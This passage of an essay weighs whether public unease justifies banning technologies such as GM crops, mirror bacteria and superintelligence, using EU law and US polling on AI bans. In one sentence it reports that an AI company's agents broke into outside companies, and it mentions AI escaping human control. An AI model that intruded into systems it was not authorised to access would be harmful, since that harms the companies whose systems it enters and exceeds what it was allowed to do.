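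Poland tried to defend a ban on genetically modified seed on ethical and religious grounds. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2009 because Poland hadn't shown that these were the law's real reasons. The judges added that a country couldn't rely on the views of part of the public to escape a common European rule.

In 2015, lawmakers changed the rule to let EU countries ban cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land use, agricultural policy or social and economic effects, as long as those reasons don't contradict the scientific assessment of environmental risk. By that October, 19 of the 28 members had opted out for all or part of their territory.

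This arrangement is more honest than the previous one, because scientists report on the danger and elected governments can still refuse the crop if they give their actual reasons. But many of the countries that forbid growing modified crops still import modified soya for animal feed, which an objection to modified crops as such would also cover. Unease seems to have led to bans mainly where they cost farmers little. Most European farmers lose little by not growing the crops, while livestock farmers would lose a lot without the imported feed.

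### Mirror life: a ban that rests on risk

Public unease played little part in the campaign against mirror life, which most people have probably never heard of. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. It couldn't evolve from existing life, but a laboratory might one day assemble it.

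*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies. The immune system normally kills the bacteria that constantly slip through small breaks in the skin and gut, but mirror bacteria might survive and multiply. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. The 38 scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

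Most of the group had started out sceptical of the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Their warning therefore carries more weight than the biotechnology industry's condemnation of human cloning. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, scientists who joined the call describe themselves as "passionate defenders" of free research who seldom ask for a ban.

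The benefits lost by not making mirror bacteria are small. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. Suppose mirror bacteria would bring a hundredth of the yearly benefit assumed for AI and could cause the same loss. A thirty-year moratorium would then give up 0.3 units of benefit, and it would be worthwhile if p × q were above 0.03%. For AI, with B = 1, the threshold for thirty years would be 3%.

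Adamala and colleagues would lift the prohibition if "compelling evidence" showed that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger. Researchers can look for some of that evidence by testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, without building a mirror organism. The President's Council on Bioethics saw no such way to test cloning.

The scientists also propose stopping well before a living cell, by forbidding anyone to make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins while still allowing research on individual mirror molecules. A workshop reported in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) likewise distinguished the molecules from self-sufficient mirror cells. There is time to write such rules, since RAND's Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, expects that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty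 years.

Official action has still been modest. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but that Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. A discussion at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) reported that preventing mirror life was still proving harder than one might think. One possible reason is that few voters are asking for a law, so unease might help to get a ban on mirror life passed even though it isn't needed to justify it.

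### Article 5: prohibiting what contradicts Europe's values

The EU's AI Act comes closer to banning AI practices on moral grounds. Its Article 5 originally prohibited eight practices, including some kinds of social scoring, software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils, and databases of faces scraped indiscriminately from the internet. The official reasons, given in the European Commission's *Recital 28*, are that such practices are "particularly harmful and abusive" and "contradict Union values" such as human dignity, freedom and equality.

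The individual prohibitions depend on harm more than that language suggests. The ban on manipulation applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban on reading emotions has exceptions for medicine and safety. Lawmakers justified it partly by the software's unreliability and partly by the power that employers and schools have over the people being watched. Better software could weaken the first reason but not the second.

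In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images or recordings of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Parliament had approved the whole package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The package also postponed other parts of the Act, so the vote doesn't measure support for the bans alone. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

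Neither new ban is pre-emptive, since the legislators justified both by the widespread use of such systems and the damage to victims. They excluded cartoonish images and nudes that don't show an identifiable person from the rule on sexual images, so it protects people from abuse rather than viewers from offence. The rule on child abuse material is closer to a moral prohibition, because it covers wholly synthetic images in which no real child appears. Even for this rule, the legislators cited a predicted harm, that the images may make violence against children seem normal.

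The new rules also do not ban capabilities, much as the ban on blinding lasers does not cover other military lasers. The legislators wrote that the prohibition should not stop companies from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. A company breaks the rule if it sells or launches a system meant to produce the forbidden material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it without significant technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by using a system to produce that material. Article 5 is therefore a poor precedent for a ban on building superintelligence.

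In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper, digital rights groups accept that the new bans concern real harms but call them rushed, since the Act already had a procedure for reviewing Article 5. They also object that companies can still export systems that are prohibited inside the EU. If social scoring violates human dignity, it presumably does so outside Europe too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement of Article 5 a year after the original prohibitions took effect, so it is hard to judge whether those prohibitions deter anyone.

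### An inquiry, a burden of proof or a decision

Widespread unease justifies an inquiry. An inquiry without a pause has little downside, and it may turn up losses that experts have left out because they aren't injuries or deaths. If a brief pause is needed to keep the question open, it sacrifices only B × T for a small T. The investigators should ask the public what it fears losing and ask specialists how likely the loss is.

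Unease alone shouldn't shift the burden of proof. If it did, developers would have to prove the safety of whichever technology people found most unsettling, and genetically modified maize might still be awaiting approval. The burden should shift when the technology could also realistically cause a catastrophe or an irreversible loss, especially one that people can't opt out of. Public feeling can help to establish that such a loss would be grave. Lawmakers should then state in advance what evidence of safety would satisfy them, and developers must be able to obtain it without first building what is banned. The mirror life proposal largely meets these requirements. Many scientists think superintelligence could realistically cause such harm, but it remains disputed whether anyone could prove it safe before building it.

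Unease never decides the matter under the precautionary principle, because the principle always allows for evidence of safety. A parliament may still conclude that a safe superintelligence isn't worth having, as European governments concluded about approved maize. It would have to defend that choice as a judgment about how people want to live, and weigh it against what patients and others would lose.

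## What does the public want done about frontier AI, and how much depends on the question?

A parliament that rejected superintelligence because people don't want to live with it would have to be right about what people want. Pollsters asked Americans about limits on AI many times in 2026, and between 21% and 68% favoured a ban or a halt, depending on the question. Much of that range comes from differences in the alternatives pollsters offered, and much less from people contradicting themselves.

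### Slower, but not stopped

Polls agree most closely about the pace of AI. In late September, the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. The poll found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

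The share of people who say AI is advancing too fast has been steady. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put it at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) put it at 65% around the start of June. It hardly moved after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into outside companies. In Pew's survey 16% weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of its three answers. But AP-NORC's extra answers went to "about right" and "too slow", so people with no opinion don't seem to default to "too fast".

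Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may not want to ban anything. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave a national sample of adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Of the respondents, 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose to slow down.

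Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, got a much higher figure that month. It asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the pause and permanent ban that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed. Both measures are now in a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. But one answer covered both measures, so voters who wanted only the pause couldn't say so. The poll also offered no alternative except leaving things as they were.

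### A ban compared with what?

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates oversight of AI to prevent catastrophes, tested how changing the comparison affects people's answers. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels and weighted the results to resemble the electorate. The full question wording is in its *AI Toplines* (2026).

The institute described three policies. "No regulation" would place no new requirements on AI developers and leave users with all responsibility for illegal activity. The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than what exists now, until research had proved such systems safe. "Regulatory guardrails" would require developers to meet safety and security standards, and their most advanced models to have protections against making bioweapons and escaping human control.

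Respondents chose between two of these policies at a time. Mandatory standards beat the ban by 66% to 21% and no regulation by 78% to 8%. The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. In each comparison, the rest weren't sure.

So support for nearly the same ban fell by 42 points, from 63% to 21%, when the alternative to it changed. A campaigner who quoted the first figure and an AI company that quoted the second would both be reporting the survey correctly.

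The three results are consistent with each other. Most people prefer standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation, and when they compare standards with no regulation directly, most prefer standards. Majority preferences aren't always consistent, even if every voter's ranking is. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

A simple set of rankings can reproduce all the results. Leaving out people who weren't sure, the ban got 79% against no regulation, and standards got 76% against the ban and 91% against no regulation. If standards are a middle course that nobody ranks last, only one division of voters gives those percentages:

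| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of voters | Ban or no regulation? | Standards or ban? | Standards or no regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards, ban, no regulation | 55% | Ban | Standards | Standards |
| Ban, standards, no regulation | 24% | Ban | Ban | Standards |
| Standards, no regulation, ban | 12% | No regulation | Standards | Standards |
| No regulation, standards, ban | 9% | No regulation | Standards | No regulation |

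The voters in the first row account for the whole swing. They vote for the ban in one question and against it in another because the alternatives differ, not because they change their minds, much as someone might choose the bus over walking and a train over the bus. This choice-set effect can explain the results without anyone being inconsistent, though the published totals can't rule out that some respondents answered at random.

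The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the vote for the ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That seems right for the 55%, but their second choice matters too. If a legislature can't agree on standards and must choose between a temporary ban and nothing, most voters would prefer the ban. American voters appear more willing to compromise on AI than the senators were on cloning.

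The comparison also favours standards because their description lists protections that would keep AI from evading human control, and respondents had no reason to doubt that these would work. Many supporters of the superintelligence statement want a prohibition because they think nobody knows how to build such protections, and a voter who agreed with them might well rank the ban first. The institute's ban was also broader than the statement's, covering every system more powerful than those of June 2026. So 21% is a poor estimate of how many people would choose a ban on superintelligence alone over standards.

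Changes in wording seem to matter less. In 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's first letter, YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 58%, 61% and 60%, and differences that small could be due to chance.

Mentioning slower progress doesn't reliably reduce support either. In *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress, 79% of voters wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release, but only 57% wanted more oversight even if it slowed progress. In the Quinnipiac poll, however, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The word "independent" may have raised support, since 74% in the same poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

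### The trouble with agreeing

The AI Policy Institute also asked whether people agreed that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can show they can control them. Of those polled, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed, yet only 21% of the same sample chose a ban over standards.

The two answers are compatible. A rule requiring developers to show they can control a system before building it is a kind of standard, and the statement didn't mention making anything illegal. It also concerned only AI smarter than humans. Most of the 82% can therefore be counted as supporting a condition on building superintelligence, but not a general ban on more powerful AI.

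The 82% is probably also too high, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out (acquiescence, or agreement bias). In an American experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked half their respondents whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% did. They asked the other half whether social conditions were more to blame, and about 57% agreed. The two percentages add up to 117, so at least about 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

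The AI Policy Institute didn't test the opposite of its statement, so the size of the bias is unknown. If 17% of its respondents agreed only out of habit, the 65% who meant it would still be a solid majority, but a much smaller one. People may also have found the statement hard to reject because it included no opposing argument. When the institute proposed mandatory safety tests before release and included the objection that they would slow innovation and give government too much control, 71% were still in favour.

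People can also approve of two policies without revealing which one they want more. In the survey for Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published, nearly three-quarters of 2,000 American adults backed slow, regulated development and just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause. These shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third must have backed both. A legislator can't tell from the figures which policy those people would give up first.

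### Guardrails for a data centre

Voters' preferences followed the same order when the AI Policy Institute asked about data centres, with rules first, a ban second and no rules last. 57% preferred to keep new data centres out of their community, while 21% preferred to allow them with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, only 38% wanted to keep them out and 47% accepted them. Voters preferred guardrails to no rules by 73% to 6%.

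The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* presents the 19-point drop in opposition as evidence that voters care less about the buildings than about whether they come with rules. But the guardrails covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers who lose their jobs, and none of them would lower a household's electricity bill. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*.

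It is odd, then, that the guardrails swayed so many people. Some may have thought that a company under strict rules would behave better in general. Others may oppose data centres because they are the one part of the AI industry they can vote against locally, and feel less need to do so once somebody is regulating AI itself. Or people may have judged the proposal mainly by the features they were shown, without thinking about the water at the time.

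### Do people have an opinion to report?

In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers are "non-attitudes", which people make up on the spot when asked. He used a survey in which the same people answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, including whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business.

Many people changed sides on that question from one interview to the next. Their 1956 answers matched their 1958 and 1960 answers about equally well. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the closer match. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the rest answered as if at random. Later researchers found that people will even give opinions on laws that don't exist. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a fictitious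 "Public Affairs Act", about a third of them took a side.

Polls about AI are likely to include answers from people with no real opinion, since the Program for Public Consultation (2025) found that 35% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the concerns over it. But the best evidence suggests that people aren't just guessing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the answers that 1,241 Americans gave in early spring and again in summer 2026. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.64 on whether AI would be good for the country and 0.55 on whether to build data centres nearby, where 1 would mean perfect stability and 0 pure chance. It was 0.66 on how often they used AI, which is a factual question, though the true answer can change between interviews.

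On Converse's extreme assumption that everyone either has a fixed view or answers at random, a correlation of 0.55 means that 55% have a fixed view and 45% are guessing. But opposition to data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the two interviews, and random answers wouldn't move so many people in the same direction. Some people changed their minds, which also lowers the correlation, so the share who were guessing must be below 45%.

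Annenberg didn't ask about banning superintelligence. Opinions about such a ban are probably less stable than opinions about data centres, because most people know what a data centre would do to their town but few can picture superintelligence.

John Zaller, another American political scientist, explained unstable answers differently in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He thought most people have too many opinions on an issue rather than too few. They have picked up various thoughts about it, some of which conflict, and when a pollster calls, they average the ones that come to mind first.

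Suppose a woman has ten thoughts about AI, six in favour of a ban and four against. When a pollster asks her opinion, she recalls three at random and sides with the majority. She will support the ban two times out of three. Now suppose the wording of the question reminds her of one of her ten thoughts, without telling her anything new. If it is a thought against the ban, such as that China might pull ahead, it takes up one of the three places and her chance of supporting the ban drops to 42%. If it is a thought in favour, her chance rises to 83%.

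According to Zaller, a person's answers to different pollsters can vary a great deal, but each is meaningful because it reflects something the person really thinks. There is some evidence that people hold such conflicting thoughts about AI. In a University of Maryland survey on a treaty against autonomous weapons, majorities found the arguments on both sides convincing.

If Converse is right about superintelligence, polling is of little use to a legislator, because there is hardly any opinion to measure. If Zaller is right, pollsters can do better by showing everyone the strongest considerations on each side before asking. A legislator should then give more weight to questions that include the real alternatives and the main objections than to questions that omit them. For AI, that means trusting the 66% for standards and the 71% for safety tests more than the 82% who agreed with a single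 statement.

### Wrong, or only dangerous?

Most of these polls measure whether people want limits, not whether they think building the technology is immoral. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison came closer to the moral question when they surveyed 2,519 American adults online in October 2025. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of respondents expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended results, and 59% said it would cross boundaries that should never be crossed.

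But only 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong "regardless of the potential benefits", and 50% disagreed. So at least about a third of the sample thought AI would cross forbidden boundaries but didn't agree that creating it was wrong. Only 24% said that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong, while 39% said it isn't and the rest took neither side. By this measure, a large minority of Americans feel moral unease about AI.

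Even the 27% may include people who object to AI because of its danger. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could say that creating it is wrong whatever its benefits. On the other hand, Eom and colleagues described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend music, and people might object more strongly to a machine that exceeds them at everything.

Fear of harm is more common. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. People who mainly fear misuse have reason to want rules about who can use a system and for what, but less reason to want a ban on building it.

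The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people regard artificial minds, has asked Americans about banning sentient AI. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025) that in 2023, 69% supported such a ban, and 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. Feeling pain wouldn't help a machine build a weapon or take anyone's job, so if people feared only what AI could do, they should have been more willing to ban smarter-than-human AI than sentient AI.

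This is the best polling evidence that some of the unease is moral, but it doesn't clearly separate moral concern from fear. People who picture a sentient machine may picture one that resents its owners, as in films, and be afraid of it. The survey also asked people whether they agreed with statements, so agreement bias may have raised both figures. And the moral concern isn't necessarily for the machine. Only 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, so many who wanted to ban it presumably would not have wanted to give it rights. They may instead have hoped to avoid having to decide what people would owe it.

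A better question would ask whether anyone should build superintelligence, assuming experts had made it safe. The Future of Life Institute's poll came close by letting opponents choose between "never" and "only once it is safe". Opponents split evenly, which suggests that, as with autonomous weapons, a substantial minority is firmly opposed.

### Other countries

Nearly all the detailed polling on bans is American, but a British survey gave similar results. YouGov questioned 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of these, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. Rules were again more popular than a ban, although people judged each proposal separately.

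International surveys have vaguer questions. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report, and 70% thought that AI needed regulation. People in emerging economies trusted AI more and were more optimistic about it than people in rich ones. In 2025, Pew also asked adults in 25 countries whether AI's growing use in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. The median shares across countries were 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally concerned and excited. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

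Americans are among the people most worried about AI in the world, so a poll of Americans is a poor guide to world opinion. Support for regulation seems to be common across many countries, but nobody has shown that support for prohibition is too.

The superintelligence statement, however, requires public support for lifting a ban, not for imposing one, and the American evidence on that point is much firmer. Only 8% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, eight in ten preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Given these results, no company could honestly claim that the American public wants it to hurry. But the voters who chose standards over a ban would let companies build more powerful systems under strict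 rules, and a ban that lasted until the public showed strong enthusiasm would overrule them too.

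## Do moral objections survive better technology, experience and deliberation?

Most people who tell pollsters what they think of superintelligence have never encountered anything like it and haven't thought about it for long. Their views might change if engineers improved the technology, if they got used to living with it, or if they studied the evidence and debated it. A legislator who permanently bans a capability on moral grounds is assuming that the objection would survive all three. If opinion does change, the reason matters too, because people can drop an objection after learning something new or after they simply stop noticing what bothered them.

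### When the machine does the job better

In *Performance or Principle*, a 2025 working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested how better technology affects opinions about using AI at work. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, people rated each occupation in their sample twice, first considering AI as it is now and then imagining an AI that does the job better than a person and costs less.

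The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with an imagined AI that was better and cheaper. These improvements were enough to change the public's answer for more than a quarter of all occupations.

Friis and Riley also developed a 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance. It measures the feeling that using AI in a role is inherently wrong whatever the benefits, and it covers concerns about dignity, betrayal and things that nobody should ever do. They classed about 12% of the occupations as off limits. At the extremes, *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports scores of 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists and 5.52 for athletes, compared with 2.17 for file clerks.

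The exact order of the occupations means little because each received only about 25 of the survey's 23,570 ratings. If individual scores typically differ from the average by two points, each average has a margin of error of about 0.8, so clergy and athletes could easily swap places, but the gap between clergy and file clerks is too large for that.

That leaves about 30% of occupations that people didn't want to automate even with the better AI, but didn't find especially repugnant to automate either. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) mentions nuclear reactor operators and bakers among the jobs where better technology wasn't enough. People may have doubted that the imagined AI would perform as promised, or they may have worried about the workers, so an objection that survives a promise of better performance isn't necessarily a principled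 one.

Support for AI as an assistant to human workers was about 94% even with current technology. People who recoil from a robot priest seem not to mind a priest who uses AI to prepare a sermon. They object to the machine taking the role, and the same model could work as a file clerk without offending anyone. This kind of repugnance can support a ban on certain uses, such as a rule that a human must run a nursery, but it gives no reason to ban building the model.

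Riley warned that the answers were hypothetical and might change once automation actually happens. The survey didn't ask people about automating their own jobs.

People consider more than performance. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 things people might do with AI or to it. Each participant judged twelve, ticking whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone.

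Their results allow a rough estimate of how far better engineering could raise a rating. Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest rating of all, 1.31. Of those who judged it, 94% called it risky and 8% saw a benefit. If engineers improved it until nobody saw a risk and everybody saw a benefit, the researchers' regression for uses by organisations suggests that the first change would add about 1.5 points and the second about 1.0. The rating would rise to about 3.8, just below the neutral point of 4, because people would still find it unnatural and think it reduced accountability.

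This is only an illustration, since the regression describes differences between uses, not what happens when one use improves. People who dislike a use may also tick "unnatural" just to express their dislike. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the five qualities predicted only 46.6% of the variation. That is still a large share, but it means plain dislike could account for more of the variation.

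People's explanations suggest that principled objections are concentrated in a few roles. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether various AI systems should be developed, and why. They distinguished cost-benefit reasoning from rule-based reasoning, such as the view that a child's teacher has to be human. Rule-based reasoning was most common in answers about an AI primary school teacher (30%) and an AI lawyer (22%), the two systems people were least willing to see developed. For an AI computer-support system, 91% of answers were based on cost-benefit reasoning.

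Mun and colleagues then asked what would change people's minds. Just over half of the answers mentioned how well the system worked, and hardly anyone said that nothing would change their mind. But respondents had to complete a sentence beginning "this should be developed if" or "this should not be developed if", which more or less required them to name a condition. Researchers who study genetically modified food have offered people an absolute statement instead, and have got very different results.

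### Opponents who say that benefits don't matter

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, analysed a 2013 survey of about 800 Americans. Of the respondents, 64% opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and 71% of those opponents agreed that it should be banned "no matter how great the benefits" and however small the risks. These absolutists, as the researchers called them, made up 46% of the sample and were more disgusted than other opponents by the thought of someone eating a modified tomato.

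If nearly half the public ignores consequences, safety data can't resolve the dispute. Gray and Schein (2016) dispute that premise in *No Absolutism Here*. They reanalysed the same data and found that among the absolutists, the belief that modified food is risky was by far the best predictor of support for restricting it. Disgust added almost no predictive power. Perceived risk predicted the absolutists' views slightly better than it predicted those of other opponents.

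Gray and Schein asked readers to consider whether child prostitution should be illegal no matter how great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes. Gray and Schein think this answer still reflects concern about harm, because people can't imagine child prostitution that doesn't harm children.

The 2013 survey gives another reason for caution. The researchers used the same statements to ask about fishing methods that kill dolphins, and 72% of those with consistent answers wanted such fishing prohibited whatever the benefits. It is hard to believe that so many people would let others starve to save dolphins. Some were probably choosing the strongest statement available to express strong disapproval.

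Later studies support both sides. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, traced absolutist answers to a tendency to be "creeped out" by strange things, which is closer to fear than disgust. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* defends the simpler explanation that people think the food is unsafe and not worth much. But Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed 1,599 people in three countries and found that an even higher share of opponents than before said they would disregard consequences. The share was 81% in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France. Those who said this were also less willing to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it.

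Psychologists have found the same pattern with AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys in which between 6% and 44% of Americans opposed a given use. In an earlier version of the paper, most opponents said they would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. The researchers later invited some participants back, up to 573 days after the original survey, for a task in which using AI would help them. The fuller version reports that people who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less. People therefore acted on their stated opposition more than a year later, even though it meant giving up a benefit.

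The opponents gave up only a little, though, and nobody's life depended on the task. They mostly justified their views in practical terms, which is consistent with Gray and Schein's claim that people who feel strongly also see harm, but also with people looking for respectable reasons after the fact.

People can hold an objection stubbornly without holding it on principle. One person may reject genetically modified food on principle, while another will never believe the studies that find it safe. A legislator who wants to know whether support for a ban will last can treat them the same, because neither will change sides. But the difference matters when the legislator asks whether the ban is justified. The second person is making a claim about harm, and if the studies are sound, that claim is false. Ronald Dworkin would have discounted it as a factual belief held on thin evidence.

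A better experiment would measure how large an AI's advantage must be before each person accepts it, and would make people give up some money to act on their objections. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered one in May 2026, with a planned sample of 1,500 Americans. Participants would compare human decisions with those of AI weapons or AI judges, while the AI's advantage in performance, equal treatment or cost rose in steps from 1% to as much as 100%. Anyone who refused at every step would count as a "never-switcher". Participants could also double a $100 donation to a group that opposes AI in that field by giving up a 75-cent bonus. This design would separate people who require a large advantage from people who refuse AI whatever the advantage, which a single statement about benefits can't do. It wouldn't remove Gray and Schein's worry that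 some people don't believe the stated figures.

### After the first test-tube baby

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the uterus, is the standard example of moral unease that faded. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said it was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England in July 1978. Within weeks, Gallup found that 60% of Americans favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. By 2013, only 12% told the Pew Research Center that IVF was morally wrong. In 2024, Gallup found that 82% considered it morally acceptable and 10% considered it wrong.

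Pollsters asked different questions in each of these years, so the figures don't form a single series. But most Americans already approved by August 1978, a few weeks after the first birth, when doctors had only one healthy baby to show them. One baby is almost no evidence about the rate of birth defects, and better evidence came later, from the health of millions of children. By that August, people had mainly gained a new picture, of a couple holding a child they had wanted for years, to set against the pictures of laboratories and glass jars.

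Leon Kass, who later used repugnance as an argument against cloning, argued in 1971 that nobody could find out whether IVF was safe without carrying out an unethical experiment on the child. Thirty years later, the President's Council on Bioethics, which he chaired, used nearly the same argument against cloning. Doctors went ahead with IVF, the children were mostly fine, and Kass withdrew his opposition to its use by infertile married couples. A permanent ban in 1971 would have prevented the births of more than ten million people, though the good result doesn't prove that the doctors were right to take the risk.

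One objection to IVF has survived this experience. IVF usually produces more embryos than a couple needs, and clinics destroy many of the spares. In the 2024 Gallup poll, 49% of Americans called destroying them morally acceptable and 43% called it wrong. Since 82% accepted IVF, at least a quarter of Americans (82 + 43 − 100) must accept IVF but think it wrong to destroy the spare embryos. Nearly half a century of healthy births answered the fear for the children, but it couldn't settle the moral worth of an embryo.

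The reversal on IVF therefore has two possible explanations, which apply to different objections. Experience showed that people who predicted damaged children were wrong. But people who believe that an embryo has a right to life can say that the public has become used to a wrong, and no opinion poll can refute them. Over generations, Europeans became used to buying sugar grown by slaves, but that was no evidence that slavery was acceptable.

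Asking what changed people's minds can help show whether they learned something or just got used to the technology. With IVF, the supposed victims grew up and could speak for themselves, and Louise Brown now has children of her own. Experience should count for more when the people who bore the risk say they are glad of the result than when only those who benefit have changed their minds.

IVF is also a biased example, because people remember the fears that came to nothing. Experience can create moral objections as well as remove them. The inventor of lobotomy won a Nobel Prize in 1949, but within a generation most doctors regarded the operation with horror.

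### Getting used to AI

Experience doesn't always reassure people. By the 2013 survey, Americans had been eating genetically modified food for nearly twenty years, and most still opposed it. IVF gives a family the child it hoped for, but someone who buys cereal made from genetically modified maize notices no benefit and may not know the maize is modified.

With AI the evidence is mixed. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, people with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable, but the correlation was only 0.22, so experience accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. People who had encountered a particular use were also more likely to accept it. This held even for uses by organisations, where someone else had often chosen to use AI, though the typical correlation for those uses was only 0.21.

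The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell whether using AI leads people to like it. People who already like AI presumably use it more. Between 2021 and 2025, even as chatbots became an everyday tool, the share of Americans who told Pew that AI's growing role in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 37% to 50%.

Superintelligence would be a much worse subject for this kind of test than IVF. If the first fifty IVF children had been ill, regulators could have closed the clinics with little effect on the rest of the world. People might not be able to switch off a superintelligence they regretted. If they came to approve of it, that might be because they depended on it for income and medicine, or because it was good at persuading them. Their approval would then be poor evidence that their earlier unease was mistaken. This is a good reason not to treat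 IVF as proof that the public will come to accept superintelligence and that present objections can be ignored.

### When citizens hear the evidence

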